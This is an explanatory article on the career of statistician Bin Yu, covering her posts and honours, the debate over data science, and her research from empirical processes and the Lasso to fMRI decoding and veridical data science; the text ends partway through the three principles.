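# Bin Yu: her career in statistics and the path to veridical data science

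## Who is Bin Yu, and what posts and honours has she held?

Bin Yu is a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, where her professorship also covers electrical engineering and computer sciences. She became known for mathematical work on statistics and information theory, and later for collaborations in neuroscience, genomics and remote sensing. Her best-known recent work is "veridical data science", a method for checking whether a conclusion drawn from data agrees with reality and still holds under reasonable changes in how the analyst reached it. She has also led one of the main statistical societies, and used that post to argue that statisticians should claim data science as their own.

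Statistics is the study of how to draw conclusions from incomplete or noisy data. In machine learning, which developed mostly within computer science, a computer finds patterns in examples and uses them to predict new cases. Data science is a newer and looser term for the whole process of getting answers from data. Yu (2014), in *Let us own data science*, named three pillars on which most people would agree: computer science, statistics and mathematics, and knowledge of the subject under study. An analyst can test a model by setting aside part of the data, fitting the model to the rest, and comparing its predictions with the held-out part. A model that has only memorised its examples will predict the held-out data badly. Sampling uncertainty, an older concern, is the possibility that a different sample would have given a different answer. If half of all voters favour a candidate, a random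 poll of 1,000 will usually land within about three percentage points of 50 per cent. The margin is roughly 2 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), so halving it takes four times as many people.

### Training and posts

Yu comes from Harbin, in north-east China. A middle-school teacher, Jianye Chen, trained her in mathematics and continued to advise her in college, according to *Bin Yu* (2018), a profile in Amstat News, the magazine of the American Statistical Association (ASA). Yu told Berkeley Lab in 2019 that growing up in the Cultural Revolution, when she saw relatives persecuted for their beliefs, left her unafraid to voice an alternative view because she knew "that what is seen as true is not always true".

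Yu earned her bachelor's degree in mathematics at Peking University in 1984. That year she joined an exchange programme to the United States named after the geometer S. S. Chern, according to the International Chinese Statistical Association's notice *Distinguished Achievement Award 2013* (2013). At Berkeley she moved from mathematics to statistics, finishing a master's degree in 1987 and a doctorate in 1990.

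Yu had two doctoral supervisors, Lucien Le Cam and Terry Speed. Le Cam was a founder of modern asymptotic theory, the mathematics of how statistical methods behave as the data grow without limit. Speed joined the Berkeley faculty in 1987, when Yu was already working with Le Cam. In a column for the Institute of Mathematical Statistics, Speed later called her his "former (50%) PhD student" and recalled how they came to work together. He had given a talk on minimum description length, Jorma Rissanen's idea that the best model of some data is the one that allows the shortest description of them, and Yu took an interest. They read Rissanen's latest paper together and went to meet him in nearby San José. Her thesis drew on both supervisors' subjects.

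After her doctorate, Yu held a postdoctoral position at the Mathematical Sciences Research Institute in Berkeley, an assistant professorship at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and a visiting one at Yale. She returned to Berkeley as an assistant professor in 1993 and won tenure in 1997. From 1998 to 2000 she took leave to work at Bell Labs, then the industrial laboratory of the telecommunications company Lucent. Berkeley made her a Chancellor's Professor in 2006, and she chaired the statistics department from 2009 to 2012. By 2013 she held her professorship jointly in statistics and in electrical engineering and computer sciences, at a time when researchers in both disciplines claimed data science as their own. She also kept up ties with Peking University as founding co-director of a Microsoft laboratory there on statistics and information technology. *Bin Yu*, a profile from the National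 Institute of Statistical Sciences (NISS), also lists visiting posts at MIT, ETH, the Poincaré Institute and the Newton Institute in Cambridge, among others.

Yu also sat on the faculty advisory committee for what became Berkeley's Division of Computing, Data Science, and Society. Huang, Roeder and Cai, announcing an award to her in 2023, credited her with a "crucial role" in shaping the division's intellectual and organisational plan. The biography that accompanied the award contains the same sentence, so the two count as one source. Because both were written to honour her, it is hard to judge from them how much of the plan was hers.

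### The IMS presidency and the argument over data science

The IMS is an international society of statisticians and probabilists. Yu became its president in August 2013 at the Joint Statistical Meetings in Montreal, the profession's big annual gathering, and served until July 2014. Some short biographies list only 2014 for her presidency.

Yu's theme as president, from her first message to members, was how statisticians could become key players in data science while others were still defining it. Computer scientists, engineers, physicists, biologists and astronomers were data scientists too, she wrote, and statisticians would likely become secondary to them unless they improved their coding, leadership and interpersonal skills. She supported the advice on coding with technical detail unusual in a president's greeting, explaining that a processor reaches its small cache almost at once, its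 main memory quickly and a disk slowly, so moving data becomes the bottleneck with very large data sets. She also recommended software packages for running a calculation on several processors, an online introduction to Python and a Berkeley graduate course in parallel computing.

In July 2014, Yu gave the customary outgoing president's address to the IMS in Sydney. She began with earlier statisticians. Helen Newton Turner, first president of the Statistical Society of New South Wales in 1947, had brought objective measurement into animal breeding and so into the Australian wool industry. Harry Carver, who founded the journal from which the IMS grew, had trained for a year as an ordinary cadet at an Air Force school, then returned to Michigan to teach air navigation. In a 1943 textbook he told students to use computing machines instead of logarithms. Herman Hollerith invented the punched-card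 machine because officials expected the 1890 US census to take 13 years to process, and the law required a new census every ten. Yu drew on Turner and Carver to describe the data scientist's work as a combination of statistics, domain knowledge, computing, collaboration, and communication with outsiders, which she abbreviated to SDC³. She concluded that statisticians had long been doing a large part of the data scientist's job, and that no other discipline did more of it.

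Turner and Carver are well-chosen examples, but perhaps not representative ones. They were unusual people, and a profession does not take on the habits of its most adventurous members. Yu partly conceded this. She quoted an IBM description of data scientists as inquisitive people who question existing assumptions and take their conclusions to an organisation's leaders, and she wondered how many academic statisticians would recognise their own job in it.

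Yu argued that although statisticians already did the work of data science, they needed the name to attract students and money. Computer scientists had coined a new term for each development, from data mining to deep learning, while statisticians had kept a single word that most people still associated with counting and the census. She imagined an 18-year-old looking up both fields on Wikipedia and finding statistics dull. To show that the teenager's brain likes novelty, she cited scans from her work with a Berkeley neuroscience laboratory, in which activity rose at the start of a film clip and soon fell. This is very weak evidence about how people choose a degree. Her better evidence was that master's programmes in data science drew many more applicants than those in statistics, though she gave no figures, and that the Moore and Sloan foundations had set up three data science centres. There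 was also a precedent, since Jeff Wu had proposed in a 1998 lecture at the University of Michigan that statistics should rename itself data science.

Her request to individual members was milder than Wu's proposal. They could put "data scientist" next to "statistician" on their websites if their job was partly data science. Her more serious demands were for critical thinking, parallel computing, and the leadership and public speaking skills that let a statistician work with outsiders. She summarized these for Twitter as "Think or sink; Compute or concede; Lead or lose". She wanted departments to reform their introductory courses and offer online ones that combined statistics with computing. She also called for white papers to persuade deans and funders to pay for new positions, and for someone to fix the Wikipedia pages. Above all, she told her audience to work on real problems in fields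 such as genomics, neuroscience and astronomy, and trusted that relevant methods and theory would follow. Her own research had largely developed this way since the 2000s.

Terry Speed, Yu's former supervisor, had made the fullest case against the new name six months earlier. In the January 2014 issue of Amstat News, he asked whether statisticians were doing "such a bad job that we need to rename ourselves data scientists". Since this appeared before the Sydney meeting, he was responding to a mood in the profession, not to Yu's speech. Jon Wellner, a later IMS president, quoted the passage in his address *Teaching Statistics in the Age of Data Science* (Wellner, 2017).

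Speed wrote *Trilobites and Us* just after a workshop on the future of statistics, where he heard that his profession marketed itself poorly, did too little computing and taught non-specialists badly, among other failings. He accepted most of the criticism, but not the idea that statistics needed a new name. "Did any species ever avoid extinction by adopting a new name?" he asked. Student numbers in statistics were rising fast around the world and employers wanted far more statisticians than they could find, which is hard to reconcile with a failing brand. He thought Google, Amazon and the National Security Agency would bring interesting problems, but that these would never be more than a small part of what statisticians could do, and that the profession could not train enough people to meet such organisations' needs anyway. He allowed that he might be wrong.

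Speed and Yu disagreed about how much a name can achieve, but their views were closer than their titles suggest. Both wanted statisticians to compute more and to know some other science well. Both also claimed John Tukey as an ancestor. Yu read his 1962 paper "The Future of Data Analysis" as an early definition of data science, while Speed read it as proof that data science had no forebears of its own. In Sydney, Yu used another of Speed's columns, which collected outsiders' unflattering impressions of statisticians, including those of a scientist who wanted only "actionable insight".

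Speed proposed waiting ten years to see who was still talking about data science, and the result went against him. By 2017 Wellner could already point to programmes in "Statistics and Data Science" at Yale and the University of Texas at Austin, and Berkeley later put the words in the title of a division. But Speed's doubts about the emergency also look reasonable, because statistics was in demand under its old name. Wellner showed government projections of 34 per cent growth in jobs for statisticians between 2014 and 2024, against 11 per cent for computer and information research scientists.

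Jan de Leeuw, the founder of the statistics department at the University of California, Los Angeles, objected to what statisticians do rather than what they call themselves. On 15 July 2014, the day after the Sydney meeting closed, he wrote on Twitter that statistics would remain "a minor subfield of data science" for as long as it went on emphasising assumptions, models and inference. Anyone who agreed with him would expect little from a change of name alone. Peng (2014), in *Jan de Leeuw owns the Internet*, replied a day later that many statisticians would be quite content with a minor role. In his view, they had ignored data cleaning, reproducibility and computing on large data sets because none of these fitted the usual curriculum, and data science had grown by taking up that work. He thought statisticians should "take on the challenge of data science and own it", which is very close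 to Yu's title.

Mark Craven of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, whom Wellner also quoted, advised universities planning data science degrees that no single unit could or should own the area, and that they should build on partnerships between departments. He was not replying to Yu, but his advice fits her three pillars better than her slogan about owning data science does. Her next steps were less proprietary than the slogan. She announced an IMS conference with Microsoft Research, planned for 2015, on how statistics and machine learning could contribute to each other, and in 2015 she and Richard Davis started a data science group within the IMS.

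### The all-male lectures

Speed and Yu were allies on another matter, the shortage of women among invited speakers. Each year the IMS chooses statisticians and probabilists to give its Wald, Rietz and Medallion Lectures. IMS (2012) announced ten speakers for 2013, all of them men, with nine to speak in Montreal and one at a meeting in Colorado. Speed noticed when he received the Montreal brochure, and he wrote a furious column about it in the IMS Bulletin of June/July 2013. He had counted 15 keynote speakers across all the participating societies, only one of them a woman. He recalled that ten years earlier he and others had fought to get a statement of principle adopted to prevent this, and that nobody had enforced it.

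The column had an effect. In her first message as president, Yu reported that the IMS Council had just discussed how to bring more women into the lectures, led by her predecessor, Hans Künsch. She widened the question to other under-represented groups and suggested steps that members could take themselves. Departments could recruit students from these groups and mentor them so that they stayed. Members of prize and conference committees could list qualified women and minority candidates separately before choosing, so that nobody overlooked them. In Sydney she announced that from 2015 anyone in the community could nominate lecturers. She presented this change alongside a membership drive for young researchers and did not describe it as a remedy for the imbalance, though it affects whose names reach a committee. Yu later gave two of these lectures herself, the Rietz in 2016 and the Wald in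 2023.

### What the honours recognise

Yu held a Guggenheim Fellowship in 2006, which supports mid-career scholars and artists on the basis of their past work. Academies also honour a body of work, but their existing members elect the new ones. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Bin Yu* dates her election there to 2013, in the section for mathematics, applied mathematics and statistics. A year later, while she was still IMS president, the National Academy of Sciences (2014) elected her as one of 84 new members, for "distinguished and continuing achievements in original research". According to IMS's *US National Academy of Sciences elects new Members* (2014), that academy is a private body under a congressional charter of 1863 that advises the federal government on science, technology and health.

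Yu received the 2018 Elizabeth L. Scott Award, which commemorates a Berkeley statistician who worked to advance women's careers in universities. The Committee of Presidents of Statistical Societies (COPSS), which gives joint awards on behalf of the North American societies, presents it every other year, according to *Bin Yu Receives 2018 Elizabeth L. Scott Award* (2018), a notice from IPAM, a mathematics institute in Los Angeles. COPSS's *2018 E. L. Scott Award Winner* (2018) lists her leadership, her work for diversity and her record of "consistently mentoring and encouraging women students and new researchers" before her research.

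In June 2021 the University of Lausanne's Faculty of Business and Economics awarded Yu an honorary Doctor of Business Analytics. The university's *Dies Academicus 2021* (2021) gives her contribution to machine learning as the reason, which shows how far her work had moved from mathematical statistics. She had already given the 2012 Tukey Memorial Lecture of the Bernoulli Society, a society for probability and mathematical statistics, and the 2019 Breiman Lecture at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences.

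At a meeting in Toronto in 2023, Yu received two of the highest distinctions in statistics, the Wald Memorial Lectures and the COPSS Distinguished Achievement Award and Lectureship. The Wald is a series of lectures, so the speaker can develop a subject at length. The COPSS award, formerly named after the British statistician R. A. Fisher, goes to scholars whose methods have made a marked difference to scientific investigation. COPSS cited her for information theory, for statistical and machine learning methods, for work with scientists in several fields, and for "outstanding dedication to professional service, leadership, and mentoring". Her COPSS lecture was on veridical data science. In the abstract, published in COPSS's *2023 Distinguished Achievement Award and Lectureship Winner* (2023), she argued that analysts make judgment calls at every step, from framing the question to cleaning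 the data and reporting the result, and that these choices create uncertainties well beyond the sampling uncertainty that statisticians have traditionally measured.

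## What did she contribute to statistics and machine learning?

Yu's early research dealt mainly with sampling uncertainty, the traditional concern of statistics. Her doctoral thesis, "Some Results on Empirical Processes and Stochastic Complexity", covers how closely sample averages match the true averages and how briefly a model can describe a set of data. She worked on averages with Le Cam and on description length with Speed.

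### Averages of dependent data

The share of heads in a long run of fair coin tosses approaches one half. Machine learning needs a stronger guarantee, because an algorithm compares many candidate rules on the same data and keeps the one with the fewest errors. Each rule's error rate is an average over the sample, and with enough rules, some will do well by luck. An empirical process is the collection of all the gaps between these sample averages and the true averages.

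Around 1970 Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis proved that even the largest gap shrinks to zero as the data grow, if the rules are not too flexible. They measured flexibility by the number of ways the rules can divide a set of points into two groups. Rules of the form "yes if the value is above some cutoff" can divide ten points on a line in only 11 of the 1,024 conceivable ways. A class of rules with this kind of limit is now called a VC class, after their initials.

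The classical proofs assume independent observations. A central step compares the sample with a second, imaginary sample and swaps observations between them, which does not change the probabilities involved if the observations are independent. Swapping daily temperatures would break up runs of hot and cold days. Because of these runs, 365 daily readings also contain less information than 365 independent ones.

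*Rates of Convergence for Empirical Processes of Stationary Mixing Sequences* (Yu, 1994) extended the theory to dependent data that are stationary and mixing. A sequence is stationary if its statistical behaviour does not change over time, and mixing if the dependence between past and future fades as the gap between them widens. A mixing coefficient measures the dependence left at a given gap, and is zero for independent data.

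Her proof cuts the sequence into blocks. For example, 10,000 observations might form 200 blocks of 50. Any two odd-numbered blocks then have at least 50 observations between them, so they are almost independent if dependence fades quickly. Yu replaced them with independent blocks that have the same internal dependence as the originals, and the mixing coefficient limits the resulting error. The classical theory then applies to whole blocks instead of single observations. She handled the even-numbered blocks the same way. Longer blocks make the replacement more accurate but leave fewer blocks to average over.

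If the mixing coefficients shrink slightly faster than k^(−s) as the gap k grows, the largest error over a VC class shrinks like n^(−s/(1+s)), where n is the number of observations. For s = 1 the rate is n^(−1/2), the usual rate for independent data. For s = 1/2 it is n^(−1/3), so halving the error takes eight times as much data, rather than the four times needed at s = 1.

Arcones and Yu (1994), in *Central limit theorems for empirical and U-processes of stationary mixing sequences*, studied the shape of the errors' distribution rather than their size. Analysts need this shape to calculate a margin of error. Machine learning theorists later used the block argument to prove guarantees for algorithms that learn from time series, and probabilists obtained results for more general kinds of mixing. All these results are hard to apply because the mixing coefficients of a real series are usually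 unknown and difficult to estimate.

### The shortest description

Rissanen's minimum description length principle favours the model that gives the shortest description of the data. He measured length as the number of bits needed to send the data using the model, plus the bits needed to send the model itself. The second part penalises models flexible enough to fit noise.

Claude Shannon's information theory connects probabilities with code lengths. An efficient code gives short codewords to likely outcomes, and the ideal length for an outcome of probability p is −log₂ p bits, so an outcome with probability 1/8 takes three bits. Conversely, the codeword lengths of any code that a receiver can decode without ambiguity define a set of probabilities, because the sum of 2^(−length) over all codewords is at most 1 (Kraft's inequality).

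Encoding 1,000 coin tosses with a fair-coin model takes 1,000 bits, one for each toss. If 600 of the tosses are heads, a model with a 60 per cent chance of heads takes about 971 bits, plus about five to state the 60 per cent, since each fitted number takes roughly ½ log₂ n bits in large samples. The total is about 976 bits, so the biased-coin model gives the shorter encoding. With 520 heads, a model with a 52 per cent chance of heads would take about 1,004 bits in total, so the fair-coin encoding would be shorter.

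*The Minimum Description Length Principle in Coding and Modeling* (Barron, Rissanen and Yu, 1998) surveyed the theory behind this. It considers a sender who knows the family of models but not the right parameter values. In hindsight, one member of the family always gives the shortest code, but a receiver who does not know which one cannot decode the message. A usable code therefore needs extra bits, called the regret. Yuri Shtarkov had already found the code with the smallest worst-case regret. It takes the highest probability that the family can give to each possible data set, then divides by the sum of these probabilities over all data sets so that the results add up to 1. The logarithm of that sum is the code's regret.

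This code is often hard to compute. The survey describes two alternatives, one that averages over parameter values and one that predicts each observation from those before it. Their lengths differ from this code's by a vanishing amount. The predictive version remains useful for neural networks. The penalty of ½ log₂ n per parameter makes little sense for a network with more parameters than training examples, but an analyst can still add up the network's prediction losses as the data arrive.

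Barron and colleagues also argued that statisticians need not assume that their data are a sample from an imaginary population, an assumption nobody can verify. The aim is to find good models rather than a "true" one, though the method still finds the true model in the long run if it is among the candidates. But someone has to choose the candidates, and they acknowledge that no algorithm can find the best model among all computable ones.

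### Networks, images and sound

At Bell Labs, Yu worked with Jin Cao, Drew Davis and Scott Vander Wiel on measuring computer networks. Network managers want to know how much traffic goes from each origin to each destination so they can plan capacity or trace faults. Measuring this directly is usually not feasible, but routers readily report the total traffic on each link. A router joining four local networks gives eight totals, one in and one out for each network. There are 16 origin–destination pairs if traffic can return to the network it came from, so many different combinations of traffic fit the same eight totals.

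*Time-Varying Network Tomography* (2000) also uses fluctuations. When traffic from A to B surges, the count coming in from A and the count going out to B rise together. If the flows are independent of one another, how much these two counts vary together shows how much the A-to-B traffic varies. The model then links this variability to average volume through a power law, which allowed the four researchers to prove that router data determine the averages. Yehuda Vardi, who introduced the term network tomography in 1996, had used a more rigid model in which the variance equals the mean.

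Because traffic changes during the day, Yu and her colleagues refitted the model in a moving window. They also constrained the estimates to be positive and match the observed totals. The method's weak point is its assumptions, because checking them requires the direct measurements it was meant to replace. Later researchers got more information from large commercial networks by changing routes so that the same traffic crossed different links.

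Yu's work on noisy images also appeared in 2000, although it began at Berkeley before she went to Bell Labs. *Adaptive Wavelet Thresholding for Image Denoising and Compression* (Chang, Yu and Vetterli, 2000) uses the wavelet transform, which turns an image into coefficients that record local averages and local differences at several scales. Edges and textures produce a few large coefficients, while noise spreads over all of them. Setting small coefficients to zero, moving the others towards zero by a fixed amount, and transforming back therefore removes much of the noise. The fixed amount, called the threshold, is difficult to choose.

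Their threshold is T = σ²/σₓ, where σ² is the variance of the noise and σₓ is the standard deviation of the clean signal in one subband, a group of coefficients with the same scale and orientation. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10, its variance is 100. In a subband with much detail, where σₓ = 20, the threshold is then 5 and a coefficient of 12 becomes 7. In a smooth subband, where σₓ = 5, the threshold is 20 and the same coefficient becomes zero. The method estimates σₓ from the variance of the noisy coefficients, which is the sum of the signal and noise variances. In the detailed subband, an observed variance of 500 would give σₓ = √(500 − 100) = 20.

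The formula is an approximation, which the three researchers checked numerically. For the distributions they considered typical of natural images, its expected squared error was within 5 per cent of the minimum. They then tried it on four standard test photographs, comparing its error with that of the best threshold chosen using the clean image. The error was within about 5 per cent of this benchmark for the two smoother pictures and usually within 6 per cent for the two detailed ones, though up to 20 per cent worse when there was little noise. The formula beat SureShrink, a leading method by David Donoho and Iain Johnstone, most of the time, by up to 8 per cent. Some of this advantage arose because SureShrink sometimes switches to a much larger fallback threshold. Without the fallback, SureShrink's underlying rule did about as well as the new one, and sometimes slightly better.

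In a companion paper, *Spatially Adaptive Wavelet Thresholding with Context Modeling for Image Denoising*, Chang, Yu and Vetterli (2000) let the threshold vary within a subband. They estimated the signal strength at each point from coefficients with similar surroundings, so that smooth areas, where noise is most visible, got a high threshold and edges got a low one. Combined with a more redundant wavelet transform, this method outperformed the best single threshold per subband, even one chosen using the clean image. Neural networks trained on large collections of images now give better quality than thresholding, but the formula is still easy to understand and takes very little computation.

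Yu also helped design a method of compressing audio at Bell Labs, with Gerald Schuller, Dawei Huang and Bernd Edler. The method, published in 2002, was meant to be "perceptually lossless", discarding only what listeners cannot hear. It first filters the sound according to a model of hearing before rounding it, so that louder sounds mask the rounding errors. It then compresses the rounded signal without further loss by predicting each value from earlier ones. Separating the two steps kept the delay short, which matters for live sound. According to Huang and colleagues, Bose's wireless speakers used a coder that Yu had helped develop.

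### Boosting and the Lasso

Florida State University's *Myles Hollander Distinguished Lectureship 2026* lists boosting and sparse modelling among Yu's fundamental contributions to theory. Boosting builds an accurate predictor from a weak one by applying it repeatedly, each time to the errors left by the previous rounds. In the 1990s researchers noticed that boosting could run for many rounds with less overfitting than they expected. Peter Bühlmann of ETH Zurich and Yu explained this in 2003 for a simple version that minimises squared error.

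Suppose the weak predictor captures 30 per cent of what remains of a broad trend in each round. After ten rounds, only 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 per cent, of the trend is missing. If it captures 1 per cent of what remains of a jagged, noisy pattern in each round, it has captured less than 10 per cent of that pattern after ten rounds. The missing part of the real trend shrinks exponentially, while the fit to noise grows slowly. Stopping early is still worthwhile because the fit to noise keeps growing, and the number of rounds controls how complex the final predictor is. The detailed results are for linear predictors, so they only partly explain current practice, in which most boosting software uses decision trees.

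Sparse modelling means finding a model that uses few of the available variables. In principle, statisticians can do this by comparing the description lengths of models built from every subset of the variables, but 32 variables have more than four billion subsets. The Lasso, which Robert Tibshirani introduced in 1996, is much faster. It chooses coefficients β to minimise ‖Y − Xβ‖² + λ‖β‖₁, the squared prediction error plus λ times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. The penalty pulls all coefficients towards zero and sets many exactly to zero. Users naturally assume the remaining variables are the ones that matter.

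Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, worked out when this reading is right. Their "irrepresentable condition" is

|C₂₁ C₁₁⁻¹ sign(β₁)| < 1 for every irrelevant variable.

Here C₁₁ contains the correlations among the relevant variables, C₂₁ contains those between the irrelevant and relevant variables, and sign(β₁) contains the signs of the relevant variables' true effects on the outcome. The condition applies to the coefficients from an ordinary regression of each irrelevant variable on the relevant ones. If each coefficient is multiplied by the sign (+1 or −1) of that relevant variable's true effect, the sum must lie strictly between −1 and 1.

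Suppose two relevant variables are uncorrelated and have effects of the same sign, and an irrelevant variable has correlation r with each. The total is then 2r, so the condition holds when r = 0.4, which gives 0.8, but fails when r = 0.6, which gives 1.2. If the effects had opposite signs, the total would be r − r = 0 and the condition would hold in both cases.

The failure occurs because the Lasso shrinks the two true effects, which leaves part of each in the prediction errors. Let t be the covariance between these errors and each relevant variable. The Lasso can leave a variable out only if its covariance with the errors is at most t. The irrelevant variable is correlated with both relevant ones, so its covariance with the errors is 2r × t. At r = 0.4 this is 0.8t and the variable stays out, but at r = 0.6 it is 1.2t and the Lasso must include it.

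More data do not always help the Lasso find the right model. Zhao and Yu simulated 1,000 observations with r = 2/3 and true effects of 2 and 3, and the Lasso picked the irrelevant variable first and never dropped it. When they changed the effects to −2 and 3, the Lasso could find the right model.

They proved that, for a fixed number of variables, the condition is almost necessary and sufficient for the Lasso to find the right variables and signs as the sample grows. The "almost" covers cases where the total approaches 1. For a number of variables that grows with the sample, they proved only that a slightly stricter version is sufficient. Nicolai Meinshausen and Bühlmann had independently found a similar condition for a related problem, as had Hui Zou for linear models.

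The condition is often hard to satisfy. Zhao and Yu drew random correlation matrices and counted how many satisfied it. With 32 variables, 83.1 per cent did when four were relevant, but only 1.3 per cent did when 16 were. With 256 variables, none of the 1,000 matrices satisfied it once 64 were relevant. Real data may have weaker or stronger correlations than these matrices, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

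An analyst cannot check the condition directly, because it depends on which variables are relevant. It always holds if every correlation is below 1/(2q − 1) in absolute value, where q is the number of relevant variables, but for ten relevant variables that limit is about 0.05, which few real data sets would meet. So when variables are strongly correlated, selection by the Lasso is weak evidence that a variable matters. Zhao and Yu pointed to an older suggestion to treat the selected variables as a shortlist and search its subsets afterwards. Zou's adaptive Lasso, also from 2006, addresses the cause by penalising large coefficients less. Yu later helped show that the Lasso can still estimate the coefficients well when it selects the wrong variables, so the failure matters most to someone who wants an explanation rather than a prediction.

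### Clouds over the Arctic

Yu's work on Arctic clouds began with a problem in climate science. Clouds reflect sunlight and trap heat. In the slides for her talk *Arctic Cloud Detection based on Multi-angle and Hyperspectral Satellite Images*, Yu (2007) called uncertainty about their effect one of the greatest obstacles to predicting the climate. Climate models predict some of the strongest warming in the Arctic, where satellites have to distinguish white clouds from white snow and ice.

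Yu worked with the statistician Tao Shi, the meteorologist Eugene Clothiaux and Amy Braverman of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory to detect clouds over the Arctic. They used MISR, an instrument on NASA's Terra satellite that views each place from nine angles. MISR's existing algorithms searched for clouds, but Shi, Yu and colleagues (2008) searched for clear ground in *Daytime Arctic cloud detection based on multi-angle satellite data with case studies*.

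The method uses three measurements. The first is the correlation between the vertical view and a slanted one. NASA aligns the images to the ground, so surface features match from every angle, while a high cloud appears in a different place in each image. Low clouds shift very little, but smooth ones scatter more light forward than snow does, so the second measurement compares brightness at the two angles: (slanted − vertical) / (slanted + vertical). The third is the variation in brightness within a small patch. Simple cutoffs on the three measurements separate clear pixels from cloudy ones. A second version uses those results, instead of hand-labelled examples, to train a standard classifier that gives each pixel a probability of cloud.

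The cutoff method classified all five million pixels that experts had labelled, and was right on 92 per cent of them. One of MISR's two operational algorithms covered only 27 per cent of the pixels, with 80 per cent accuracy, and the other covered 70 per cent, with 83 per cent accuracy. If those accuracies refer to the pixels each algorithm classified, the two algorithms labelled about 22 and 58 per cent of all the pixels correctly.

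The advantage over other instruments was much smaller. Terra also carries MODIS, which views only straight down but records 36 wavelengths. Shi, Clothiaux and colleagues (2007), in *Detection of daytime arctic clouds using MISR and MODIS data*, found that the standard MODIS cloud product was 90.7 per cent accurate in partly cloudy scenes and 93.4 per cent in completely clear or overcast ones. The two instruments were more useful together. In partly cloudy scenes, the MISR cutoffs and the MODIS product agreed on about 75 per cent of pixels and were right on 96.5 per cent of those. The researchers used the agreed pixels to train a classifier for the rest, and their best automatic method was 94.5 per cent accurate over all 57 scenes.

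These figures probably overstate every method's accuracy. The experts labelled the middles of clear and cloudy areas and mostly avoided the edges, where classification is hardest, so Shi and colleagues described their 2007 accuracies as upper bounds. All the scenes came from one satellite path over the Arctic Ocean, northern Greenland and Baffin Bay, between April and September 2002. Yu's 2007 slides give 87 per cent for a version of the cutoff method on another selection of data. More recently, in *Cloud Detection over Sea Ice Using a Neural Network and Multi-Angle Imaging*, Mosadegh and Nolin trained a neural network on MISR images from several Arctic regions and seasons.

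## How did work with scientists lead her to veridical data science?

In the Arctic project, Yu could check her answers against experts' labels, but she had nothing comparable for the questions raised by her long collaboration with Jack Gallant, a neuroscientist at Berkeley. In the collaboration's best-known result, published in September 2011, Shinji Nishimoto, Gallant, Yu and three colleagues reconstructed film clips from the brain activity of people watching them. Time magazine listed the method among the year's 50 best inventions as "mind-reading computers".

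### Film clips from brain scans

Three members of Gallant's group each watched about two hours of short film excerpts in a functional MRI (fMRI) scanner, according to Scientific American's *How Neuroscientists Observe Brains Watching Movies*. fMRI tracks blood flow, which increases where nerve cells are active. It divides the brain into small blocks called voxels, each containing hundreds of thousands of cells. For every voxel, the researchers built an encoding model, which predicts the brain signal from the film. One part of the model was a bank of filters that respond to patterns of a given size, position and motion on the screen. The other described how nerve activity leads to a slower change in blood flow.

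To reconstruct a film from a scan, they reversed the model using Bayes' rule. The probability of a clip given the scan is proportional to the probability of the scan given the clip, multiplied by how likely the clip was beforehand. The researchers took candidate clips from 5,000 hours of YouTube video that did not include the test clips, and ranked them by how well their predicted signals matched the measured ones. According to *Decoding fMRI activity evoked by natural movies* (2011), a post on the neuroscience blog xcorr, weighting the candidates by probability typically averaged only two or three clips and did not work well, so the team averaged the top 100 instead. This judgment call helps explain why the reconstructions are blurry.

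The reconstructions had the right shapes and motion but not the exact contents of the films, according to Berkeley Science Review's *Decoding the Mind's Eye* (2013). Each was a blend of other people's videos from a library, so it could only show what was in that library. Each viewer needed a separate model, because brains differ too much for one person's model to work well on another. Gallant Lab's *Brain Decoding* (2026) still describes current methods as "relatively primitive" and rules out covert use, since the equipment is large and even small head movements spoil the measurements.

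### Which models to believe

The reconstructions showed that the encoding models predicted well. Yu also wanted to answer a harder question: which visual features drive each voxel. The film model had 26,220 features, and the researchers used the Lasso or a form of boosting to select a few for each voxel. Because the features were correlated, a slight change in the data could alter the Lasso's selection while barely affecting its predictions. Analysts usually set the Lasso's penalty by cross-validation, holding out each part of the data in turn and keeping the penalty that predicts best. This does not check whether the selected features stay the same.

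In *Stability*, Yu (2013) pointed out that the length of a recording is a judgment call. An experimenter who collected two hours of data might have stopped ten minutes earlier, so a scientific conclusion should hold without those ten minutes. She called this kind of stability a minimum requirement for reproducible science. Reproducibility was then a growing worry in biology, and she cited a study of 788 retracted papers that attributed 545 of the retractions to error.

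With Chinghway Lim, Yu turned the requirement into a formula. They fitted the Lasso several times, leaving out a different block of data each time, and measured how much the predictions disagreed:

ES = average of ‖ŷᵥ − m‖² / ‖m‖²

Here ŷᵥ contains the predictions from fit v, and m is the average prediction over all the fits. If three fits predict 9, 10 and 11 for a single observation, ES is about 0.007. If they predict 5, 10 and 15, it is about 0.17. The method looks for the penalty with the smallest ES, but never allows a larger model than cross-validation would.

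Yu tried this on 2,088 voxels with clear signals, using a reduced set of 8,556 features. The average number of features per model fell from 58.8 to 24.3, while the correlation between predicted and measured signals fell only from 0.506 to 0.499. In the three voxels she displayed, the remaining features were also closer together on the screen, which is plausible because cells in the early visual areas respond to small regions. In simulations, the method made far fewer false discoveries but missed some true ones. Yu thought this caution acceptable, and perhaps desirable, in a climate of "over-claims".

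The brain data also led Yu, Noureddine El Karoui and others to a theoretical result. They found that when errors follow a double-exponential distribution, which has heavier tails than the bell curve, minimising squared errors works better than minimising absolute errors once there are more than about 0.3 variables per observation. This is an exception to the usual advice, which is to minimise absolute errors when large errors are common so that a single one has less influence. Simulations using data from an fMRI experiment supported the result, which gave Yu some reassurance about using squared errors in the film project.

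A model that ignored the data and always gave the same answer would be perfectly stable. Yu's later framework therefore requires a model to predict well before anyone checks whether its conclusions are stable.

### Three principles

Yu developed this framework with her former student Karl Kumbier. She told CDO Magazine that it was "10 years in making" and a substantial expansion of the 2013 paper. *Veridical Data Science* (Yu and Kumbier, 2019), first titled "Three principles of data science", sets out three principles and was published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2020. In later slides, Yu (2025) explained that "veridical" covers both truthful conclusions and a truthful account of how the analyst reached them.

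Predictability means a model should accurately predict data it has not seen. Held-out data from the same source show whether a pattern is real in that setting, while data from another city or laboratory show whether it applies elsewhere.

Computability means that an analysis must be feasible with the available time and computing power. A biologist studying 1,000 regulatory factors would have about 166 million three-way combinations to search, and so must restrict the search and explain how. The principle also covers simulations based on the real data, where the analyst knows the right answer and can check whether a method finds it.

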